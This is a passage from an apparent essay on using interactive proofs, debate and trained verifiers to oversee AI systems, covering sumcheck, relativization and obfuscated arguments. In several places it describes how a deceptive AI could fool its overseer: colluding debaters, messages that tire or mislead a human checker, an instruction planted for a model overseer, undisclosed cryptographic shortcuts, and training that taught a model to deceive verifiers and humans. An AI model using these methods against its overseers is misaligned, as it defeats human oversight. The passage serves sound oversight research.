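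A weaker test is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answer changes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined cases in which a language model gives the same wrong answer every time, and found that these errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger. Four representative error-detection methods all clearly struggled to detect them. A detector that drew on a second model did better, which suggests that an overseer gains more from outside information than from asking the same model again.

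*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The study ran four models repeatedly on the same tasks and counted how many different sequences of actions each one took. Overall, agents that behaved consistently were right more often. On the hardest tasks, this pattern reversed for three of the four models, and 52 of the 61 consistent cases were incorrect. A high failure rate was to be expected, since the study defined hard tasks as those on which the models averaged below 40%. It also classed only about 70% of the failures as cases of an agent committing to a wrong answer. The reversal still matters for oversight because an overseer most needs help with hard tasks.

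Wrong reasoning can also look as orderly as correct reasoning. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 language models answered 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, some of which contained a misleading detail. The detail made the models less accurate, but their explanations remained coherent and their answers stable across five rounds of testing. An overseer looking for contradictions or hesitation would have found few signs of the errors.

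*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) compares logical constraints between answers to parity checks, which computers use to detect errors in stored data. A parity bit records whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even, so changing any single bit breaks the check. Logical constraints are usually much looser, since each covers only a few answers and most leave several possibilities open. The paper describes adjusting a model's answers to satisfy as many constraints as possible. If two false answers support each other and conflict with a true one, this procedure may well change the true one.

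Logical checks alone cannot close this gap, however many the overseer runs. Suppose an AI invents a future in full detail and answers every forecasting question as if that future were certain, giving a probability of 1 to everything that happens in it and 0 to everything else. These answers satisfy all ten of Paleka and colleagues' conditions exactly, because the conditions hold for every logically possible future, including those that never happen. The overseer can catch this AI only by comparing an answer with something she knows independently.

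In its last step, the sumcheck verifier compares the prover's final claim with a value it computes for itself. Lund and colleagues' proof covers even a cheating prover that keeps every answer consistent with its earlier ones for as long as possible, since contradicting itself sooner would not improve its chances. The verifier nearly always catches this prover too, because the random choices almost certainly leave its final claim false.

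## Human judgement as a black box, and why IP = PSPACE then fails

If part of a formula stands for a lawyer's opinion of a contract clause, the sumcheck verifier can't rewrite that part as a polynomial and can only ask the lawyer, who then acts as an oracle, as in the contract example. Complexity theorists have proved that for almost every oracle, some problems solvable in polynomial space with access to the oracle have no single-prover interactive proof, even if the verifier can also query the oracle.

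### Oracles and relativization

An oracle A is a function that assigns yes or no to every string, and an algorithm with access to A gets each answer in one step. A superscript marks this access. PSPACEᴬ is the class of problems that an algorithm with access to A can solve using polynomial memory. IPᴬ is the class of problems that have an interactive proof when the verifier and the prover both have access to A.

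A theorem relativizes if it stays true whenever all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The proof that interactive proofs cannot go beyond PSPACE relativizes, because the algorithm that searches the tree of possible conversations can consult the oracle wherever the verifier would. But the proof that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof does not relativize.

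*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) recounts how theorists once used oracles to judge which problems were out of reach. In 1975 researchers built one oracle for which P equals NP and another for which the two differ, so no relativizing proof can settle that question either way. John Hopcroft wrote in 1984 that nobody had yet solved a problem with conflicting oracle results of this kind. Whether IP equals PSPACE was such a problem, because the two classes are equal if the oracle itself answers PSPACE problems and differ for many other oracles. Shamir proved them equal for computation without an oracle, and he could do so only because arithmetization uses the formula's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

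### Where the proof breaks

The formula in the previous section was (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃). Suppose we replace the second bracket with a lawyer's judgement of a contract clause. Let x₂ mean that the clause charges the client a penalty for late delivery, and x₃ that it excuses delays outside the client's control. The lawyer rejects a clause that has the penalty without the excuse, and accepts the other three versions. Her answers happen to match the old bracket, but the verifier doesn't know that.

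The protocol runs as before until the verifier needs the value of g at its random numbers 10, 3 and 7. The first bracket is 10 + 3 − 30 = −17. For the second, the verifier needs the lawyer's judgement at x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 7. The lawyer can judge a clause with a penalty or without one, but no clause has a penalty that is "3 modulo 101", so she has nothing to judge.

If the verifier restricted its random numbers to 0 and 1, which correspond to real clauses, a cheating prover could tell the truth about one value and lie about the other in each round. The verifier would catch the prover only if it picked the value the prover lied about in every round, with a 1/2 chance each time. With 100 variables, that would happen less than once in 10³⁰ attempts.

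The missing value does exist. Exactly one polynomial matches the lawyer's four answers and has degree at most 1 in each variable. It is 1 − x₂ + x₂x₃, and its value at (3, 7) is 19. The verifier can also calculate this from the answers themselves, by giving each version of the clause a weight and adding up the weights of the versions she accepts:

| Penalty (x₂) | Excuse (x₃) | Lawyer's answer | Weight at (3, 7) |
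|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | accept | (1 − 3)(1 − 7) = 12 |
| 0 | 1 | accept | (1 − 3) × 7 = −14 |
| 1 | 0 | reject | 3 × (1 − 7) = −18 |
| 1 | 1 | accept | 3 × 7 = 21 |

The weights of the accepted versions add up to 19. If she had accepted the remaining version too, the total would be 1, so the verifier needs all four answers. Four are easy to get, but a clause with 100 such features has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ versions. At nearly every point in a large field, all of them have nonzero weights, so a verifier missing a single answer cannot know the value.

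The prover may know all the answers, but the verifier cannot trust it to report the value of the lawyer's polynomial. In the earlier example, a prover that falsely claimed 5 satisfying assignments had to defend the value 47 in the last step, when the true value was 81. If the verifier relies on the prover for the polynomial's value, the prover can report that it equals 21 at (3, 7). Since −17 × 21 ≡ 47 (mod 101), every check passes and the verifier accepts the false count.

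### Three results on how far the failure goes

This example shows that one protocol breaks, but not whether a cleverer one could replace it. Theorists had partly answered that question before Shamir proved his theorem. In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, Sipser and Fortnow (1988) constructed an oracle A for which some problem in co-NPᴬ has no interactive proof. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate. For instance, if the question is whether a contract is free of unacceptable clauses, the certificate for "no" is an unacceptable clause. Since PSPACEᴬ contains co-NPᴬ, IP and PSPACE differ for this oracle.

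A single, specially constructed oracle shows only that no relativizing proof can establish IP = PSPACE. Because of it, people believed for a while that co-NP had no interactive proofs even without an oracle. Fortnow himself then helped prove that it does, in the work with Lund, Karloff and Nisan that led to Shamir's theorem.

Chang and colleagues showed that the failure is typical. They proved that IPᴬ differs from PSPACEᴬ with probability 1 when A is a random oracle, which answers yes or no to each string according to a separate coin toss. Their example is the question of whether A answers yes to an odd number of the strings of length n. An algorithm with little memory can query all 2ⁿ strings in turn, using a single bit to record whether the count of yes answers so far is odd. A verifier has time to query only a small share of the strings, so it cannot check the result, whatever it asks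 the prover.

Suppose an AI correctly claims that a lawyer would approve an odd number of a contract's 1,000 passages. If her verdict on passage 312 were reversed, the claim would be false. But a cheating prover could still send the messages that an honest one sends when the claim is true, and the verifier would notice a difference only in runs where it asked the lawyer about passage 312. So if the verifier always accepts true claims and accepts false ones at most 1% of the time, it has to ask about that passage in at least 99% of runs. The same is true of every other passage, so the verifier must ask the lawyer about at least 990 passages on average. To be certain of rejecting false claims, it must ask about all 1,000.

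The client wants to know whether the lawyer would approve every passage, not whether the number of good passages is odd. But a claim that the lawyer would approve them all can be made false by one reversed verdict too, and it also takes 990 consultations to check. If an AI claims instead that the contract has a bad passage, it can point to that passage, and the lawyer needs to read only that one. Chang and colleagues prove a general version of this too, showing that for almost every oracle A, co-NPᴬ contains problems that have no interactive proof.

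These results allow the cheating prover unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. Cryptographers often get more efficient protocols, called arguments, by requiring soundness only against provers with bounded computing power. An argument is succinct if checking it takes far less work than doing the computation. In the random oracle model (ROM), all parties can query the same random function, called the oracle. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no succinct argument in this model can cover computations that themselves query the oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that the output may depend on every oracle answer being right, in which case the verifier has to check every one. Assuming that the AI has limited computing power is therefore not enough to restore the guarantee.

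### Does a result have to relativize to matter for AI safety?

In June 2025 UK AISI's alignment team turned these results into a rule of thumb, which Chen and colleagues quote: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The team reasons that people can answer questions, but nobody can write a person down as a circuit or evaluate one at points of a finite field. A protocol that needs to do either is useless when the answer depends on human judgement.

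The team calls this a heuristic and allows that someone may find an application where it fails. It is meant for messy settings where human judgement determines the answer. Checking whether an AI multiplied two matrices correctly requires no human judgement, so results that do not relativize apply in full. The team also considers relativizing necessary but not sufficient, because giving both parties the same oracle represents what people can and cannot judge, but not the limits of what the AI can work out.

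Human judgement is also not random. The argument about passage 312 assumes that one verdict can change while the other 999 stay the same. But a lawyer who would accept a penalty of £1 million would presumably accept the same clause with a penalty of £900,000, so if she rejected the smaller penalty, she would reject the larger one too. Links like this give the verifier more than one place to catch a lie. Chang and colleagues concluded that results about random oracles do not reliably predict what happens without an oracle. Their theorem proves that for nearly all possible patterns of judgement, no protocol can work. Human judgement could be an exception, so anyone proposing a protocol for questioning one AI about it has to say what pattern human judgement follows.

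One way to find a pattern is to train a model to predict human judgements. Irving and colleagues proposed this for debate, because people would not have time to judge every debate. A trained predictor is a program, and someone with its code could in principle arithmetize it, evaluate it at 3 modulo 101 and apply Shamir's theorem. But the proof would be about the predictor's outputs, not the lawyer's judgements. If the predictor matches the lawyer on 99.9% of passages and its errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of being right about all 1,000 passages of a contract. An AI that writes the contract could do more damage by looking for clauses that the predictor wrongly accepts.

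The heuristic seems sound as a default. When human judgement defines the right answer, a result that does not relativize comes with no guarantee without an added assumption about that judgement. But a ban on using such results would be too strong, since some of these assumptions may be reasonable. Chen and colleagues build protocols on two of them.

### What algebrization adds

*Algebrization*, by Aaronson and Wigderson, gives a precise account of what the verifier is missing. It changes the rules for comparing complexity classes relative to an oracle A. When the question is whether one class contains another, the simulating machine gets access to both A and a low-degree extension of A. A low-degree extension is a polynomial over a finite field that agrees with A on ordinary inputs, as 1 − x₂ + x₂x₃ agrees with the lawyer. A result algebrizes if it holds under these rules for every oracle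 and every such extension.

IP = PSPACE algebrizes. If a problem is solvable with polynomial memory and access to A, then one prover can convince a verifier of the answer, as long as the verifier can query the extension of A. In the example, the verifier would ask for the value at (3, 7) and get 19. It would multiply 19 by −17 to get 81 modulo 101, and reject because the prover's value was 47.

So the verifier needs a trustworthy source for the values of the lawyer's polynomial at points that do not correspond to any clause, but it does not need to know how she thinks. If the polynomial came from a database, someone could calculate these values from the stored entries. To calculate them for the lawyer, someone would first have to collect her answers about every possible clause, or have good reason to believe that a simple formula captures them all.

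Fortnow had taken a related approach in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*. He constructed oracles with built-in algebraic structure and showed that many theorems proved through arithmetization hold for all of them. Algebrization became the more common notion, and researchers still use it. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds* (2025) strengthens one of Aaronson and Wigderson's results by using an extension with degree at most 1 in each variable, like the lawyer's, where they had needed degree 2.

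Algebrization is a less tidy notion than relativization. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017), in *Affine Relativization*, point out that it is undefined for most types of statement and that two theorems that algebrize might conceivably imply one that does not. These problems matter little for IP = PSPACE, where the definition identifies exactly what the proof needs.

### Debate works with every oracle

A single prover is enough for all of PSPACEᴬ, for every oracle A, if the verifier needs only a tiny advantage over guessing. Chang and colleagues give such a protocol. Suppose the prover claims that a computation of 1,024 steps accepts. The prover states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through, and the verifier tosses a coin to choose one half of the computation. The prover then states the midpoint of that half, and so on. After ten tosses a single step remains, and the verifier checks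 it, consulting the oracle at most once.

If the claim is false, at least one half is false at every stage, but the coin may select the other half. A prover that confines its lie to one step of a 1,024-step computation escapes detection 1,023 times out of 1,024. A computation in PSPACE can have 2^q steps, where q grows polynomially with the length of the input, and the chance of catching the lie is then only 1 in 2^q.

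Debate replaces random coin flips with an opponent who tries to expose false claims. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, and the result holds relative to every oracle. Let M be an algorithm that solves a problem in at most 2^q steps, using polynomial memory and access to an oracle A. Alice argues that M accepts the input, and Bob argues that it does not.

1. Alice claims that M goes from its starting state to an accepting state in 2^q steps, and gives the state halfway through. (If M finishes early, it waits in its final state.)
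2. Bob chooses the half that he says is wrong, and Alice gives the state at its midpoint. They repeat this until one step is left.
3. The judge checks that step, consulting A if M does so there. Alice wins if the step is correct.

If M accepts, Alice can give the true state every time, so any step Bob reaches is correct. If M does not accept, at least one half is false whatever state Alice gives, and Bob can keep choosing a false half until he reaches a false step. The debater who is right can therefore always win. The debate lasts only q rounds, and the judge never needs a polynomial because it queries A only on ordinary strings. Conversely, an algorithm with polynomial memory and access to A can try every possible debate to find who wins under best play. So for any oracle A, debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACEᴬ.

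In the contract example, having an opponent means that the lawyer reads one passage instead of 990. Alice claims that the lawyer would approve an odd number of the 1,000 passages, and says whether the number is odd or even in each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these statements is also wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After at most ten rounds they disagree about a single passage, which the lawyer reads.

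### What debate assumes in exchange

An interactive proof is sound against every possible prover, but in debate the judge reaches the right verdict only if the debater defending the correct answer plays well. The theorem assumes that both debaters play as well as possible and that the game is zero-sum, meaning one wins exactly when the other loses. Chen and colleagues say that for real systems this requires two AI models with the same abilities and proper incentives to debate, one of which is truthful.

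The proof needs each of these requirements. Bob has to know which half is false, so he must predict the lawyer's verdicts as well as Alice can. If he can't tell and picks at random, he does no better than the coin. If he prefers to help Alice, perhaps because they are copies of the same model and share a goal, he can choose a true half and let her win. And if both AIs give the same wrong answer, neither has a reason to expose it.

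Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. The question doesn't arise in the theorem because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can find any lie Alice tells.

### How little the judge has to read

If the assumptions hold, the judge has very little to do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of the problem and of the debate transcript that a judge must read in order to decide correctly. They prove that a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, is enough for every problem in PSPACE. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also lets the algorithm use a short piece of advice that depends only on n.)

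Their method is cross-examination. Alice writes out the whole computation as a circuit, giving the value at each of its s gates, where a gate combines two bits into one. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads only Bob's choice, which takes log₂ s bits, and the values of that gate and its inputs, which take three more, even if Alice has written billions of values.

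For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at about 20, however complex the problem. That is log₂ of a million, roughly the minimum any judge needs if the answer depends on every bit of the input. Cross-examination can take more queries. Their formula gives 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates, which is still very few.

Randomness hardly helps this judge. Even if it is allowed to err with probability up to 1/3, it has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the input. In debate, the opponent finds the lie, which the verifier in a single-prover proof has to find by asking random questions.

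The small number of queries is only a rough guide to human effort. Most of the bits only tell the judge where to look, and checking a gate takes no judgement, whereas reading a passage of a contract may take a lawyer several minutes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the total changes when the judge also has to consult people about their values. They also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and do not know whether the logarithmic bound holds without this assumption.

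## What the honest prover must be able to compute

In Shamir's theorem the prover has unlimited computing power, and the honest prover uses a great deal of it. The third premise of the oversight argument is that there is an honest prover able to answer the overseer's questions, and that the overseer actually gets that prover. A real AI may be too weak to prove a correct answer, or it may be strong enough but have learned to do something else.

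### The cost of proving a true answer

In the first round of the sumcheck protocol, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable, which it can specify by its values at a few points. If the formula has 100 variables, each of those values is a sum over all 2⁹⁹ assignments to the other 99, or about 6 × 10²⁹ terms. A machine that evaluated the formula 10¹⁸ times a second would need about 20,000 years to compute one value this way.

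Some formulas have a structure that allows shortcuts, but a prover that knows the total may still have no shortcut for the other values it must compute. For example, we can build a formula with 100 variables from any formula ψ with 99. When x₁ is true, the new formula has the same value as ψ. When x₁ is false, it has the opposite of the value ψ takes when its 99 variables are flipped (true to false and false to true). Flipping all 100 variables therefore always changes the new formula's value, so exactly half of the assignments, 2⁹⁹, make it true, whatever ψ is. An AI that notices this symmetry knows the total without counting. But in the first round of sumcheck, it must also give the number of satisfying assignments in which x₁ is true. That equals the number of satisfying assignments of ψ, and there may be no feasible way to find it.

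The verifier would then reject a true claim that a mathematician could confirm in a minute by looking at the symmetry. Capable AI systems may likewise be unable to formally prove much of what they know. A strong chess engine can judge, usually correctly, that White is winning, but it can't list a winning reply to every possible defence. An overseer who accepts only proved claims can't use such judgements.

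### Proofs that an ordinary computer can give

Scaling Shamir's protocol down to easier problems does not solve this. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) write that the honest prover in the earlier protocols needs more than polynomial time even for problems that take very little memory. They wanted proofs for a more everyday situation, in which a weak device sends a computation to a powerful server and must check the result without redoing the work. One of their examples is a project that asks volunteers to search for very large primes. A volunteer could falsely report that a range contains none.

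Their proofs are doubly efficient, meaning that the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the computation itself. They describe the computation as a circuit with S gates and depth D, the length of the longest chain of gates in which each waits for the one before. For an input of length n, the costs are:

- The honest prover's time is polynomial in S.
- The verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in D and log S.
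- The length of the conversation is D multiplied by a polynomial in log S.

The verifier always accepts a correct result from the honest prover. It accepts an incorrect result with probability at most 1/2, even from a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, and repeating the protocol lowers this bound.

The protocol works through the circuit one layer at a time, starting from the output. It extends each layer's table of values to a low-degree polynomial. Sumcheck then turns a claim about one layer's polynomial into a claim about the next layer toward the input. After D layers, the remaining claim is about the input, which the verifier has, so it can check the claim itself. The honest prover's sums now run over the gates of a layer instead of every possible assignment, so the work stays manageable.

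The verifier's work depends heavily on the circuit's depth. If a circuit has a trillion gates in 100 layers, the work depends on the 100 and on log₂ S, which is about 40. If the trillion gates form a single chain, D equals S and the verifier saves no work. Long chains are common in practice. For example, a language model that reasons at length writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Later work by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum handles deep computations if they need little memory.

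Doubly efficient proofs also exclude computations that would take the prover exponential time, such as counting primes by exhaustive search. Because the honest prover and the verifier both run in polynomial time, a single computer could play both parts and settle the claim alone, so these proofs cover only problems that are already tractable. The circuit must also be regular enough for a small program to describe how its gates connect, because the verifier has no time to read the whole circuit, although one variant lets the verifier study an irregular circuit in advance. Every gate must be a known operation, so the circuit can't include a step such as a lawyer's judgement.

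Losing the hardest problems may matter least to an overseer, because a real AI can only give answers it has enough computing power to find. The overseer's difficulty is often that she lacks the time or skill to repeat the AI's computation.

### Do results about perfect play apply to real models?

In the 2020 forum post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared oversight proposals by the hardest problems they could handle in theory. He assumed that the human can solve every problem in P and that the models can be arbitrarily powerful. He said a proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for each problem in the class, the human has a strategy under which every optimally trained model gives the right answer. Debate accesses PSPACE, while one version of another proposal, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult that same model,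 accesses the class of all problems that a computer program can decide.

A commenter objected that such results do not apply to the models people will build. If P and PSPACE differ, the optimal models in these theorems would solve problems outside P, and nobody can build a machine that does that in practice. An argument that covers only those optimal models therefore does not show that any real model is safe.

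One reply to the objection was that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, whereas people and machines have fixed resources. A person can solve a small example of an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest kind in NP) but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. Hubinger described his proofs as something like analogies that help in judging how powerful the proposals are. Another participant compared them to proofs that a learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions. Real training never meets those conditions, but engineers may reasonably trust an algorithm more if it was developed from one that has such a proof. The main point of the objection largely stood. One reply accepted that arguments about optimal models need not carry over to real ones, and called for guarantees that hold for models that are not optimal.

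Interactive proofs with a single prover already have half of such a guarantee, because their soundness holds against every prover and only their completeness depends on the prover's ability. Debate is more vulnerable to the objection because its judge relies on the honest debater to expose lies.

### Debate with a limited honest debater

Brown-Cohen and colleagues answered part of the objection for debate by limiting the work the honest side has to do. In the original version, an honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. In doubly efficient debate, the honest debater runs in polynomial time and must still be likely to win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This has to hold both for a debater defending a true claim and for one attacking a false claim.

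Suppose a procedure settles the question in T steps, using memory W and consulting human judgement along the way. One of their theorems gives a debate in which the honest debater's work is proportional to T log T and the judge's work is proportional to W log T. The judge needs a constant number of human judgements, however large T is. If the procedure takes a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so arguing honestly takes roughly 20 times as much work as running the procedure, ignoring constant factors.

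An honest debater needs little computation because both sides are arguing about a procedure that either of them can carry out. The honest debater runs it, sees what should happen at each step, and can show where the opponent's account differs.

In the training that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, the debaters use what they have already learned to predict what people would say, and human raters answer only the judge's few questions. After training, no human takes part in the debate, and users trust the first model's answer unless the second points out a flaw. The second model's ability to find flaws therefore matters even more after training than during it.

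### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An AI may know that a conclusion is false but have no procedure for finding the flaw in an argument for it. Beth Barnes described this difficulty in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, and the honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false but cannot say which step is wrong. The dishonest debater may not know either. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known limitations of debate.

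For example, a computer can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, and the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run the same test on a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes, although nobody knows how to factor such a number in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

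Now suppose a dishonest debater claims that N is prime. It argues that no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides N. It splits this range into 1,000 parts and claims that each part contains no factor. Exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false, but the honest debater has no practical way to tell which. A guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, and the dishonest debater then splits the chosen part in the same way.

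In this example, the honest debater could win by showing the judge the remainder test instead. The problem is serious when the AI's knowledge comes from something like intuition and there is no test to show. The judge can't reject all long arguments in which nobody has found a flaw, because many true conclusions can be supported only by long arguments.

Brown-Cohen and Irving model the situation with two oracles. One represents human judgement, as before. The other represents the AI's intuition, from which the debaters can learn whether something is true but get no reasons that the judge could check. A debater can then learn the right answer in one step and still have no efficient way to find the false step in its opponent's argument. Doubly efficient debate avoids this problem only by assuming that the honest debater can carry out the whole procedure under dispute.

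In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) change the honest debater's task. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 parts a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't tell which estimates to challenge.

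The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion. The argument about N is not stable, because raising every estimate from 99.9% to 100% changes the conclusion from "N has a factor" to "N is prime". A true claim can have the same weakness if the only argument for it is a long series of steps that must all be correct. An honest prover then has to find a more stable argument, which may not exist.

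Obfuscated arguments cause trouble even for a lone consultant with no opponent to confuse. An overseer who suspects that a long argument is wrong cannot count on the AI to find the mistake, because even a cooperative AI may not know where it is. She can only spot-check the argument, and spot checks rarely find a single false step in a long one. If an honest consultant knows something only by intuition, it has no argument for her to check. A formal interactive proof avoids the first problem, that of locating the mistake. For example, the sumcheck verifier rejects a false total without anyone finding which assignments the prover miscounted.

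### Training a model to prove its answers

Completeness means that an honest strategy exists. For sumcheck, a programmer can write that strategy down. An AI model learns its strategy through training, which can reward it only for what the verifier accepts. If the verifier is sound, this reward is reasonable, because the model can almost never get a false claim accepted. But if the verifier is a person who makes mistakes, the same reward also encourages the model to exploit those mistakes.

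In *Models that prove their own correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum call a model self-proving if it gives an answer and then convinces a fixed, sound verifier that the answer is right. Soundness is as strong as in any interactive proof, but completeness is weaker because the model only has to succeed with high probability on inputs drawn from some distribution, such as the questions users typically ask. It may always fail on particular inputs.

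They tested this by training a small language model, with about six million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 91 and 35, the answer is 7, and the proof is two more numbers, 2 and −5, for which 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. The verifier checks this equation and that 7 divides both 91 and 35. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, so it divides 7 and can't be larger than 7.

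A model trained only to give answers was right more than 99% of the time, but it produced no proofs. After the researchers trained a model on examples of accepted proofs, it was still right about 99% of the time but could prove only about 60% of its answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded proofs that the verifier accepted, raised this to about 78%. Training on examples that also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation raised it to 96%.

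So even in elementary arithmetic, a model can give a correct answer without being able to prove it, and it may need different training to learn to do so. The user is still protected, because this verifier never accepts a wrong divisor. But the method requires an existing verifier. As Guan and colleagues note, Amit and her co-authors concentrate on computations that already have interactive proofs. They do not provide a proof system for judgements about a contract.

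In *Learning to give checkable answers with prover-verifier games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues proposed training the verifier as well as the prover. The prover is trained to get the verifier to give a particular answer, whether or not that answer is right. The verifier is trained to answer correctly, so it has to learn which messages it can trust. They tried the method with small neural networks on simple tasks.

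In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models solving school mathematics problems. They trained a small verifier to judge solutions written by a larger model, which learned in some rounds to write correct solutions the verifier would accept and in others to write wrong ones that would fool it. Over successive rounds the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time became better at judging the solutions written to help and worse at judging those written to deceive.

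Hammond and Adam-Day followed this with a more general framework, *Neural Interactive Proofs*, which they tested on the graph isomorphism problem and on checking computer code.

A trained verifier lacks the soundness of an interactive proof, since a stronger model, or one trained differently, might find deceptions that were absent from the verifier's training. It is also worrying that training a model to deceive a small verifier made it better at deceiving humans.

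### Limiting the cheating prover as well

Interactive arguments, which are sound only against provers with bounded computing power, work for a much wider range of computations than doubly efficient proofs do. With a suitable hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, the verifier can check any polynomial-time computation with little work, no matter how deep its circuit is.

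In Joe Kilian's construction, the prover writes out a long proof in a special format, in which any false claim causes errors throughout the text. It sends the verifier only the text's fingerprint. The verifier asks to see a few random places, and the prover reveals them along with evidence that they belong to the text with that fingerprint. To cheat, the prover would have to adapt the text to the questions, which requires two texts with the same fingerprint. Such texts exist because there are more texts than fingerprints. A prover with unlimited computing power could find them, so the construction is secure only if finding them is too hard for a real prover.

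Many practical systems remove the conversation. Blockchains use succinct non-interactive arguments, or SNARGs, in which a hash of the prover's own messages generates the verifier's questions. A cheating prover can then retry in private until it gets questions that suit it. Guan and colleagues point out that Flock, a SNARG published in 2026, therefore aims by default to make cheating take about 2¹²⁸ units of work. If the verifier asks its own questions and sees every attempt, an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, is enough.

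Nobody has proved that the problems underlying these systems are hard. Cryptographers believe they are because decades of attempts have failed to find a fast way to solve them. An overseer using an interactive argument assumes that the AI has not found one either, and events in late 2026 have made that assumption look less safe.

OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed that their AI systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the hypothesis that the time needed to solve the hardest examples of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the standard problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a formula true, where the formula is made of brackets with three variables each. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, both companies published proofs in ordinary language and in Lean, but other researchers had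 not yet verified them. One paper from November is titled *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), while another, *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026), still calls the result a claim.

A disproof of ETH would not directly break any encryption system, because an algorithm can take less than exponential time and still be far too slow to use. But Guan and colleagues cite a further preprint that assumes these results and derives a faster method for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Many digital signatures and some SNARGs depend on that problem being hard, and Guan and colleagues question whether it is prudent to base AI oversight on such assumptions.

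On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, which underlie newer encryption standards and some interactive arguments. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three of the papers contain results that support the security of lattice-based encryption, and the fourth describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of the standards. The attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Anthropic credited the discoveries to unreleased Claude models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*.

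None of these results lets a prover cheat in a system that people use today, and none is an attack on the hash functions in Kilian's construction. They matter for oversight because AI systems found them, and an overseer would be using these kinds of assumptions to check such systems. AI is now examining assumptions that had withstood human experts, and the more capable the AI, the less its overseer can assume that it hasn't found a shortcut.

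Interactive arguments have one advantage over encryption. An attacker can store an encrypted message and read it years later, once someone has found a better method, but a cheating prover has to find one before the conversation ends. The overseer's risk is that the AI already knows a method and has not disclosed it.

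## Soundness when the overseer makes mistakes and can be predicted

The fourth premise of the oversight argument is that the overseer carries out every check correctly and chooses questions that the AI cannot predict. The verifier in Shamir's theorem does both by definition, because it is an algorithm that can toss coins. People do neither reliably, and a language model acting as overseer has similar weaknesses. A mistake in a check or a predictable choice of questions can let false claims through.

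### Messages that affect the person checking them

Soundness must hold for every message a prover could send. This requirement is easy to meet when the verifier is an algorithm doing arithmetic. A cheating prover can send the sumcheck verifier any polynomial, but the polynomial can't change how the verifier adds.

A message can change how a person checks it. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether two meetings overlap. The AI could answer truthfully but put the two times in a table of 300 entries, or give one in London time and the other in Paris time. It could also tire her with long replies or offer a convincing reason to skip the check. If the overseer is a language model, it may treat a sentence in the reply as an instruction to accept.

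UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error. It says that people may judge an expert's message by its tone and confidence, which an AI can adopt whether or not it is right. It also says that a reviewer who sees almost only acceptable work will struggle to stay alert for the rare exception.

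In experiments with AI consultants, researchers have measured how often people accept false claims from particular AI systems. But soundness requires a limit on this rate that holds even for the most misleading message possible, and nobody knows how to calculate one for a human reader.

### Why repetition stops helping

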